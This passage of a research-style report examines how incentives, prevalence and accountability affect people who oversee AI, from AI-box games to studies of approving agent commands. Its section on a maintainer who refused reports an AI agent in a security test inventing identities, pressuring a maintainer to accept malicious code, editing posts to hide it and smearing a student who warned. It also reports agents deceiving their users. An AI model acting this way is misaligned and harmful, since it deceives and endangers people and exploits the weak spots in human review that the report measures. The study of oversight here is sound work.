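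Even a p-value of 0.1 overstates the evidence, because the regrouping relies on what Shulman said after he lost. A gatekeeper who loses has a reason to remember not caring, and nobody recorded in advance how much any of the five cared. If one of the two gatekeepers who won had been just as indifferent, moving that gatekeeper too would return p to 0.4.

### What else changed with the stakes

The small sample isn't the only problem. Several other things changed between the second game and the third:

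- **How the gatekeepers were found.** The first two sincerely believed that not even a superhuman AI could persuade them. Yudkowsky thought that the later ones were "just curious" and had accepted them because of the money.
- **Who paid.** The first two gatekeepers would have gained money by refusing, while the later ones would have lost it by giving in. People often dislike losing a sum more than they like gaining it, so the later bets may have strengthened resistance for two reasons at once.
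- **The AI player's own stake.** Yudkowsky risked $10 or $20 in the early games and could win thousands in the later ones. He described making a desperate effort and still losing, and people who badly need to win sometimes perform worse.
- **Order.** The later gatekeepers knew that Yudkowsky had won before and could prepare for a serious opponent. Yudkowsky had more practice, but may also have been overconfident, as Shulman thought.

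Every game also had a different gatekeeper, and some people are simply harder to persuade.

The way the series ended also makes it hard to tell whether higher stakes caused the losses. Yudkowsky stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. If two losses in a row were enough to make him stop, the series had to end with two losses, whatever the stakes were. Because the highest stakes came last, they would then have coincided with losses even if money had no effect.

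### Does an outside bet spoil the test?

Shulman's claim that nobody with a meaningful outside motive could be beaten is difficult to test because it counts status as such a motive. The first two gatekeepers had some reputation at stake, since they had declared that they couldn't be persuaded and played under their own names with public results, but both lost. A defender could reply that their reputations weren't a *meaningful* motive, but if the only way to tell which motives are meaningful is to see who holds out, no result could disprove the claim.

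The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that having more money at stake strengthens resistance. No gatekeeper known to have given in both had a large sum at risk and said they cared about it. But so few people have played for large sums that this could easily be luck.

In the same discussion, someone replied to Shulman that the games with large bets were the unrealistic ones, because a bet of, say, $5,000 gives a gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after coming to think that release is right. On this view, a game without money is the most realistic, provided that the gatekeeper can pretend to be in the situation.

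That condition is hard to meet because imaginary stakes can affect people much less than real ones, as they did in Holt and Laury's lotteries. Players who know they are typing to another person also know that nothing dangerous will happen if they give in. Without the bet, the gatekeeper therefore has a much smaller personal stake than a real guard would.

The reply also leaves out a real guard's outside reasons to refuse. A company would probably dismiss an employee who released a confined AI against orders, even one who sincerely thought it was right. A bet on refusing is a rough substitute for that penalty, though $5,000 is small compared with a career. In the model of yielding, the bet and the threat of dismissal both add to the stake without weakening the AI's argument.

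The objection is sound if the question is whether an AI can change what a guard *believes*. A gatekeeper with a large bet might be fully convinced and still refuse, which would count as a failure of persuasion under Yudkowsky's rules. The refusal matters for judging how secure a guard is, but it doesn't show whether the AI convinced the gatekeeper. An experimenter could record the gatekeeper's belief as well as the decision by privately asking afterwards whether release would have been right in the story.

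### Later games, and losing money to a good cause

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, played most of the later games. A user called Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI, then returned in 2013 to play another user, SoundLogic. SoundLogic had won every previous game as gatekeeper and, according to Tuxedage, truly wanted to win this one, but he released the AI. He paid $20 to play and another $40 for losing.

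Many people then offered to play, and Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for releasing the AI. Both refused to release it. An auction like this selects people who will pay a lot to play, perhaps because they are rich, curious or certain of winning. Losing $750 would probably bother rich players less than it would most people.

The games with the two new gatekeepers differed from the SoundLogic game in more than the stake. One gatekeeper, Alexei, already knew Tuxedage a little, whereas SoundLogic had been a stranger. Alexei also negotiated a rule that let him, instead of the AI player, decide what was true in the story, and he had to leave as soon as the time was up. The other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, had read Tuxedage's published advice about the game and thought he might have lost without it.

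Tuxedage had usually refused to play friends, partly because he expected a gatekeeper who knew the AI player to feel more empathy and be easier to beat. After losing to Alexei, he decided that knowing each other might handicap both players. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which a gatekeeper called Datawitch released an AI played by a housemate, Ra. They played for no money because the usual $20 would have meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-off software engineer, and Ra couldn't afford a sum large enough to matter.

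| Gatekeeper | AI player | Relationship | Lost by releasing the AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoundLogic | Tuxedage | Strangers | $40 | Released |
| Alexei | Tuxedage | Acquainted | $750 | Refused |
| Anonymous | Tuxedage | Not stated | $750 | Refused |
| Datawitch | Ra | Housemates | Nothing | Released |

Tuxedage donated the money from the SoundLogic game to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that supported Yudkowsky's work. One reason was to make it clear that he couldn't secretly return it. Alexei's $750 would have gone to MIRI too. Whether that counts as a personal stake depends on how much the gatekeeper values a donation to MIRI. Let m be the value that he puts on a dollar given to MIRI, as a fraction of a dollar in his own pocket. Then his stake in refusing is

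S = $750 × (1 − m)

If the gatekeeper doesn't care about MIRI, m is 0 and he has $750 at stake. If m is 0.8, he has $150 at stake. A gatekeeper who had already planned to give MIRI $750 that year could count the loss as his donation and be no worse off. If the money went to a cause he disliked, m would be negative and the stake would be more than $750.

Tuxedage said Alexei felt strongly about making AI friendly to humans, so m was probably above zero. But Alexei also said that he began thinking much more seriously about his defence once he had staked money. His stake was therefore probably smaller than $750, but large enough to change how he prepared. He owed the $300 fee whatever happened, so it fails Smith's saliency criterion and can't have given him a reason to refuse.

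A gatekeeper who worries about AI may benefit from losing, since each loss makes confinement look less safe. A real guard with the same worry would want to keep the AI confined. This concern applies to any game played within a community that largely agrees AI is dangerous, though there is no direct evidence that such a motive decided any of these games.

Both sides were bad at predicting the results. Before they played, SoundLogic, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 10%, 2% and less than 1%. Tuxedage put them at 95%, 90% and 85%. He won one of the three games. The two gatekeepers who beat him said afterwards that they had come close to losing, which a record of wins and losses can't show.

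### Unpublished transcripts and missing games

Yudkowsky's five games and the four in the table make nine. If stakes below $100 count as low, all four low-stakes gatekeepers released the AI, compared with one of the five high-stakes gatekeepers. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

However, that figure depends on which games are counted. Shortly before he beat SoundLogic, Tuxedage had played as gatekeeper himself, apparently for no money, and won. Adding that game raises p to 0.21. Tuxedage also reported winning as the AI against an anonymous gatekeeper, but didn't give the stake. By then he had announced a price of $3,000 to play and $3,000 more if he won, so the count of nine may leave out a high-stakes win for the AI. The test also treats the games as independent, although Yudkowsky or Tuxedage played the AI in eight of the nine.

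Nobody knows how many games go unreported. In the comments on Datawitch's account, one reader said they had won as gatekeeper but hadn't reported it because the win had seemed predictable, and wondered how many others had done the same. This is a form of the selection bias described in the previous section, but with games missing instead of people. Suppose the AI wins 10 of 100 games. If players report 90% of the AI's wins but only 10% of the gatekeepers', there will be 9 reports of each, and the AI will appear to win half the time. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says that the AI seems to win about half the time. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that a true rate of 10% could give the same impression.

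Later accounts can omit even published losses. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites Yudkowsky's wins "despite a monetary incentive not to do so" and mentions that others replicated them. The passage omits his two losses when the incentive was larger. It concludes that developers shouldn't let a sufficiently intelligent, untrusted AI hold two-way conversations. That may be wise, but the record of the games supports it less strongly than the passage suggests.

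The largest series of AI-box games is also one of the least informative. According to LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, and gatekeepers released him in many but not all. Corwin approached his gatekeepers and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's gatekeepers approached Yudkowsky. Approaching people should reduce self-selection, though they can still decline. But the two series also had different AI players and time limits, so comparing them can't show how much the recruitment method mattered.

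There are also few AI players to study. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, an account of a game that the gatekeeper won, reports that plenty of people applied to be gatekeepers. If far fewer people are willing to play the AI, adding gatekeepers will improve estimates of how well a few persuaders do but reveal little about other persuaders.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a player broke the rules, for example by offering a real bribe. Tuxedage reduced this problem by letting previous opponents read some of his transcripts and confirm that the games were genuine. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested asking a trusted third party to read each transcript and answer a few set questions, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI safety. This would protect the players' privacy while ruling out some other explanations for a loss.

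One drawback of publishing everything is that it would change the game. Datawitch said the conversation would probably have gone differently if the players had not expected privacy. Another reader thought that a gatekeeper who expected publication would have a huge incentive to refuse, to avoid looking gullible. A real guard would probably have that incentive too, since an employer would keep the logs and examine them after an escape. Keeping the conversation secret therefore removes part of the personal stake that would help a real guard refuse.

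## Checking AI advice and approving AI actions

An AI-box gatekeeper knows that the other player wants to get out, whereas people who oversee AI at work mostly review a long stream of advice, code or commands to find the rare harmful item. How strict they should be depends on prevalence, the share of items that are faulty or dangerous, which can differ greatly between an experiment and a workplace.

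### How suspicious a reviewer should be

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of making decisions from uncertain evidence. Suppose a reviewer notices some evidence x about an item, such as an odd web address in a command. The evidence ratio is

L = P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe)

An L of 10 means that this evidence turns up ten times as often in dangerous items as in safe ones. Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss (approving a dangerous item) and F the cost of a false alarm (flagging a safe one). Flagging is cheaper on average when

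P(dangerous | x) × M > P(safe | x) × F

By Bayes' rule, P(dangerous | x) / P(safe | x) equals L × p / (1 − p). Substituting this and rearranging gives the best threshold:

flag the item if L > (1 − p)/p × F/M

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the prevalence is 34%, the threshold is (0.66/0.34)/20, or about 0.1, so the reviewer should flag an item even when the evidence points fairly strongly towards safety. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the threshold is 999/20, or about 50, so the reviewer should approve an item unless there is strong evidence that it is dangerous.

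The number of dangerous items this rule catches depends on the reviewer's skill. Suppose the suspicion an item arouses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for dangerous items is centered 2 units higher than the curve for safe ones. A reviewer with no bias toward calling items safe or dangerous would then judge 84% of items correctly.

| Setting | Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Dangerous items caught | Safe items flagged |
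| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 34% | 20 | 0.1 | 98% | 57% |
| Workplace | 0.1% | 20 | 50 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Workplace, costlier misses | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row and follows the best rule each time. A developer who used the 98% from the test as a forecast for the workplace would still be badly wrong, even though no one was lazy. Keeping the test threshold at work would not solve this, because in every 1,000 commands the reviewer would stop more than 560 safe ones to catch about one dangerous one.

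In the second row, review is hardly worth doing. Approving everything would lead to a loss of 20 units per 1,000 commands, from the one dangerous command. The best reviewer reduces that to about 18, before counting the time spent. Review makes sense at this prevalence only if each miss causes a much larger loss, as in the third row, or if the reviewer is much better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

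Reviewers are guided by what they personally lose from each kind of mistake. If a participant on a flat fee loses nothing by missing an error and a few seconds by raising a false alarm, M is zero and the participant has no financial reason to flag anything. The formula also uses the prevalence of errors that the reviewer expects, which an experimenter can change with a sentence in the instructions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of the participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been.

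### Why vigilance gets more expensive as AI improves

An employer can pay reviewers for accuracy, so that they earn less when they miss errors. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that reviewers need more and more pay to stay vigilant as the AI improves and its errors become rare. A company might then rationally delay using AI, let the AI work unchecked, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

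A small example shows why. Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer 10 cents' worth of effort and always reveals a fault, and that the employer pays a reward R for each item that ends up correct. A reviewer who checks earns R − $0.10. One who just accepts the AI's work earns R whenever the AI is right, which averages (1 − p)R. Checking pays only if

R > $0.10 / p

The reward per item therefore has to exceed $1 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $10 at 1% and $100 at 0.1%.

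Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that better payment rules can slow this growth but can't stop it. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. For someone who values each dollar equally, it has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. Spot checks on ordinary items don't help, because those items are almost always right.

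The proof assumes that pay can't go below zero, which rules out fines. An employer could threaten dismissal instead, but that works only if the job pays enough to be worth keeping, so vigilance would still be expensive. The proof also leaves out duty and pride. Bastani and Cachon advise managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. This claim about psychology is plausible, but their economic argument doesn't establish it.

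Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of items, ρ, and pays a bonus b for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. The expected gain from checking is then at least ρ × b, however good the AI is. With errors planted in 5% of items and a bonus of $2, that minimum is 10 cents, which covers the effort in the example.

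Planted errors also change the best threshold, because they make errors more common. With 5% planted and 0.1% natural errors, and a miss still 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 50 to about 0.9. The reviewer with a skill of 2 units would then catch 85% of the dangerous items instead of 17%, but would flag about 17% of the safe ones instead of 0.2%. All of this assumes that the reviewer can't recognise a planted error. Yin and colleagues suggest, as one option, reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which look natural but may run out.

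### Paying people to think for themselves

Reviewers who would rather not make an effort have a reason to accept AI advice even when they could do better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to explain this overreliance, which means following AI advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Let A be the chance that the AI is right, H the chance that the person would be right, g the reward for a correct answer, b the penalty for a wrong one and c the cost of working it out. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the advice when

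A ≥ H − c/(g + b)

Suppose someone working alone would be right 80% of the time, would pay a penny to avoid the effort of working out an answer, and earns 6 pence for a correct one. They will accept any advice that is at least 63% likely to be right. If a correct answer earned 60 pence, they would accept only advice that is at least 78% likely to be right. In this model, people can over-rely on advice without misplaced trust, because a perfectly informed person would do the same.

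Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy on 180 Americans from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, who received £1 for taking part. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, and for each one they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. The researchers had picked the pictures so that people generally did better than the AI on a third of them. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen it themselves and the AI had low confidence on that picture. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80 from their answers.

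| | Reward only | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Chose for themselves, but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64% | 63% | 65% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |

The bonuses changed participants' behavior far more than their performance. Some participants in the bonus groups admitted taking the independent route just to collect the money, then entering the AI's answer. The matching answers in the table also include cases where participants honestly agreed with the AI, so the rate of gaming must be lower than 45%.

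The accuracy gains are less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, which in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people would give a t-statistic of about 0.5. They report 5.04, probably because their method of weighting participants made the sample seem larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant by any reasonable method.

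A bonus for independence can also make people rely on the AI too little. The targeted bonus reduced acceptance from 73% to 52% on pictures where the AI did better than people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the model predicts. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Paying such people to ignore the AI would make that problem worse.

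An earlier experiment with penalties, *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), had weaker results than its title suggests. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw an AI's opinion and could change their answers. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Some participants received a fixed sum. Others read that each mistake would cost them 80 cents of a possible $2 bonus on half of the reviews, and 10 cents of a possible $1 bonus on the rest. At the higher stake, people switched to correct AI advice more often than those on fixed pay, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. At the lower stake, they were worse at resisting it.

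Accuracy was 48% or 49% whatever the pay, about what guessing would give. Participants seem to have lacked the skill to benefit from more effort, as with the hardest puzzles in the Nairobi experiment. The penalty was also weaker than it looked, because three mistakes used up the whole $2 and people who are wrong half the time make about four mistakes in eight reviews. In a second experiment, Haduong and Smith highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction to help people judge it. At the lower stake, participants again resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay, and accuracy didn't improve.

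Haduong and Smith discarded about 75% of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so even these results come from the more attentive workers. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a larger registered trial, now under way, in which 400 people from Prolific count objects in pictures with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A correct answer earns 25 cents, and the penalty for a wrong one is 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, assigned at random. The researchers had posted no results when they last updated the registration in September 2026.

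### Answering for mistakes

Reviewers can have reputations and jobs at stake as well as bonuses. Psychologists studied such stakes in aviation long before AI agents existed, in research on automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights for course credit. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events, and they knew it sometimes made mistakes. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong instructions, and students followed them 3.92 times on average, although they knew their gauges were always accurate.

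Trust in the aid can't fully explain these errors, because the students thought it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also gave more correct responses with the aid (89) than without it (84), because it helped with the ordinary events. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much worse a missed event is than the mistakes the aid prevented.

Accountability means expecting to justify one's performance to someone else. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that it can improve performance. People in the experiment made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance.

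Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance in an interview, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Airline pilots already answer to their employers and passengers, so the interview may have added little. The link with felt accountability came from a post hoc analysis, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

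The difference between students and pilots matters for oversight studies that recruit from the public. If accountability has more effect on people who aren't already accountable, an experiment with students or online workers would exaggerate the benefit to a company of adding a sign-off procedure for its professional reviewers. It would also underestimate how well those reviewers perform without one.

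### Wrong work that looks finished

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece, professionals who often check grades. Each teacher saw a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh (the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (the fair grade was 2). The teachers also saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, and then gave their own grade.

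When the original grade was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The original grade was 3 points from the fair one, so both groups corrected only about half of the error. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, based on a regression estimate of a 0.30-point difference. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

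Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh AI grade, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. A company choosing staff to supervise AI might well prefer these people.

Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, so teachers weren't paid for accuracy, and no real student's grade was at risk. Many invitations went out through official school email lists, which may have made some teachers want to look conscientious to their employer. Because every grade was wrong, the experiment can't show how often teachers would wrongly change a correct one. It is most useful for comparing the two labels, which the researchers assigned at random, and is a poor guide to how many errors teachers would catch among real grades that are mostly correct.

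Programmers have a related problem, since code can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge six coding tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the tests, and in two it had a fault that the tests missed. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants were paid for their time, and the agent was part of the study rather than one they used at work.

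Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a much better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though finding a fault also gives people more work to do. Advanced programmers fixed more silent faults than beginners (57% compared with 17%), but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

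Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, so they were almost certainly aware that someone was studying their attention, but they still missed most of the silent faults. Watching people evidently doesn't guarantee that they check carefully, although these participants might have missed more faults if no one had been watching.

A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, but 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 40%. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure as after it. If the effect is real, participants would have been more alert than they would be in a job where faults are rare, because two-thirds of the tasks had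 a fault.

Deception by an agent may be even harder to notice. In an experiment with 303 people, compromised agents misled their own users in everyday and professional situations, and fewer than one user in ten realised it. In some of these situations, experts in the relevant field were more easily fooled than other people.

### Approve or deny

AI coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes the largest collection of such decisions, about 409,000 from 40,000 plays of a browser game. Players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure, and a mistake can freeze the game for a couple of seconds. Players were unpaid, many probably came from the programmers' forum Hacker News, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats.

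Players missed about a third of the threats on average. They missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of the commands that went beyond what the agent needed, such as reading a file of cloud passwords. The threat that players missed most often had a harmless-sounding name and ran a script that sent data to an outside server. 65% of players approved the request, even though the script's contents were visible just above it.

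Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% stopped the agent from deleting old build files, a routine step. In 35% of plays, the player caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything. A third of the commands were dangerous, so blocking nearly everything can be a sensible strategy in the game, but it would make an agent useless at work.

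Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with far fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers understood it to be a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

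Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention randomising when the command appeared. If it wasn't randomised, part of the drop could reflect which testers were still working by then. Someone who gets through 50 requests quickly may have been approving without reading from the start.

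The testers' low catch rate has at least two other possible causes, and the threshold formula shows how they could combine. Suppose one request in 50 is dangerous and a tester has the 2-unit skill described earlier. If a miss is 20 times as bad for the tester as a false alarm, the best rule catches 71% of dangerous commands. If the two are equally bad, it catches 17%. The second case may describe the testers better, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk. Anthropic doesn't say whether their pay depended on catching anything. A developer protecting a real database would have more to lose. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, so the testers may not have been unusually careless.

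The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how often either the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, so a fair comparison needs to include these false alarms. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to support a change that lets its agent work for longer without interruption. But the gap is wide enough that false alarms would have to be very common to reverse the conclusion. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

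Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review risky changes to live systems.

| Study | Pay | Recruitment | Prevalence | Tie to the agent or employer | Errors caught |
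| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goulas and colleagues | €0.50 to charity for finishing | School email lists, school boards and forums | 100% | Some invitations came through the employer | About half of each error, on average |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | For time | People who knew basic Python | 33% silent faults, 33% visible ones | None reported | 39% of silent faults |
| scalex.dev | None | Visitors to a game website | 34% | None | About 66% |
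| Anthropic | Paid, rule not stated | Research vendor | One command per session | The agent's maker sponsored the study | 13.6% |

The formula predicts that people catch fewer threats when threats are rare, and the last two rows fit that prediction. But they can't show how much of the difference came from prevalence, self-selection or what people knew about the task, because all three changed together. The game's players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, while Anthropic's testers thought they were there to write code. In Yan's study, where prevalence was similar to the game's, the participants who ruled on every action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones.

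### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent made requests of one person who had not volunteered for anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most of it came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

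In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then used a false account to try to discredit the student.

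The maintainer's position differed from a participant's in nearly every way this report has discussed. No experimenter was paying for the decision or hoping for a particular result. The project, its users and the maintainer's reputation were really at risk. The people asking were strangers, and refusing strangers is socially easy. Malicious contributions are presumably rare, so the maintainer had no special reason to expect one, at least before the warning.

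This case shows that a person can refuse a persistent and deceptive AI agent in real life, so the poor results in the permission studies aren't inevitable. It doesn't establish how often people refuse, since one refusal in one attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. We also can't tell why this maintainer refused, because the real stakes, the lack of a relationship and the student's warning were all present at once. In another open-source project, an agent defended its faulty work with so many replies that a maintainer eventually gave in and accepted one of the patches.

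Known cases are also a biased sample, because a maintainer who approves malicious code without noticing does not know to report it. This bias affects AISI's case less than most, because AISI had records of all 122 runs and searched them for successes as well as failures. It found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

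The student's warning suggests that open review may be safer than approval by one person. If five people independently examined a change and each had only the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance that at least one would object is 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%. The chance of stopping the change could be much lower, because real reviewers influence one another and the person in charge may ignore an objection. An attacker can also improve its chances by approaching more projects. If an agent approached ten projects whose maintainers each had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept the code is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

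## Studies of how well AI persuades people

Most of the AI systems in the approval and coding studies presented their work and waited for a decision. The agent trying to get a maintainer to accept malicious code also argued for it under several false names. Persuasion studies measure how effective that kind of arguing can be.

These studies involve two easily confused stakes: what the persuader earns by succeeding, and what the persuadee gains or loses by giving in. In the model of yielding, paying a human persuader can strengthen the pull of the argument, because people with money to win prepare more and try harder. Paying persuadees for correct answers changes their own stake instead. A finding that AI beat "highly incentivised" humans concerns only the persuader's stake, and the people the AI persuaded may have had nothing to lose.

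In the first three experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, human persuaders could win up to £1,000 and persuadees received a flat fee. In the fourth, persuadees also had £1 to keep or give away. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz that rewarded both persuaders and persuadees. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used only AI persuaders, so only the persuadees had a stake.

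| Study | What a human persuader could win | What the persuadee could gain or lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, opinions | Up to £1,000, plus bonuses for some | Nothing |
| The same, donations | Up to £1,000 | £1 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | £10 | £10 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No human persuaders | Up to £4 |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | No human persuaders | Up to about £3 |

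### What the paid persuaders achieved

The four experiments with debaters and canvassers covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the three experiments on opinions, the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had an effect of about 13 points. This means that people's agreement with a policy ended up about 13 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than it did among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

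| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Performance pay per conversation | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | £12 | £0.12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament qualifiers | £24 | £10 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | £2.60 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | £11 | 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
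| 43 of the debaters after coaching | £30 | £13 | 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The performance pay in the table is roughly each group's total prizes and bonuses divided by its number of conversations. In every group but the first, the best four persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. For each conversation, the qualifiers and debaters also earned £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's. The top tenth of the ordinary people won £10 each.

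Pay, skill and preparation mostly rise together down the table, so we can't tell from the results how much pay contributed. The qualifiers, for example, did 2.5 points better than the ordinary people. They earned twice as much per hour and could win large bonuses, but they were also the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a four-round tournament, which gave them practice.

The canvassers are a partial exception to the pattern. They had the highest hourly pay and a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but no paid preparation or practice, and they did about as well as the qualifiers. Their £140 an hour was no incentive to persuade by Smith's saliency condition, because a canvasser who changed nobody's mind would still have earned it. Their performance pay was only about a quarter of the qualifiers', so their results don't show that money is useless. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to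 different rates of pay, so the effect of pay can't be separated from that of skill.

The persuaders also had little chance to learn from their pay, because they got no feedback on individual conversations until the coaching. But AI's lead is probably too large for weak motivation to explain all of it. The researchers assessed 275 people individually in the first two experiments, and the largest estimated effect among them was 4 points below the AI average.

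### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation.

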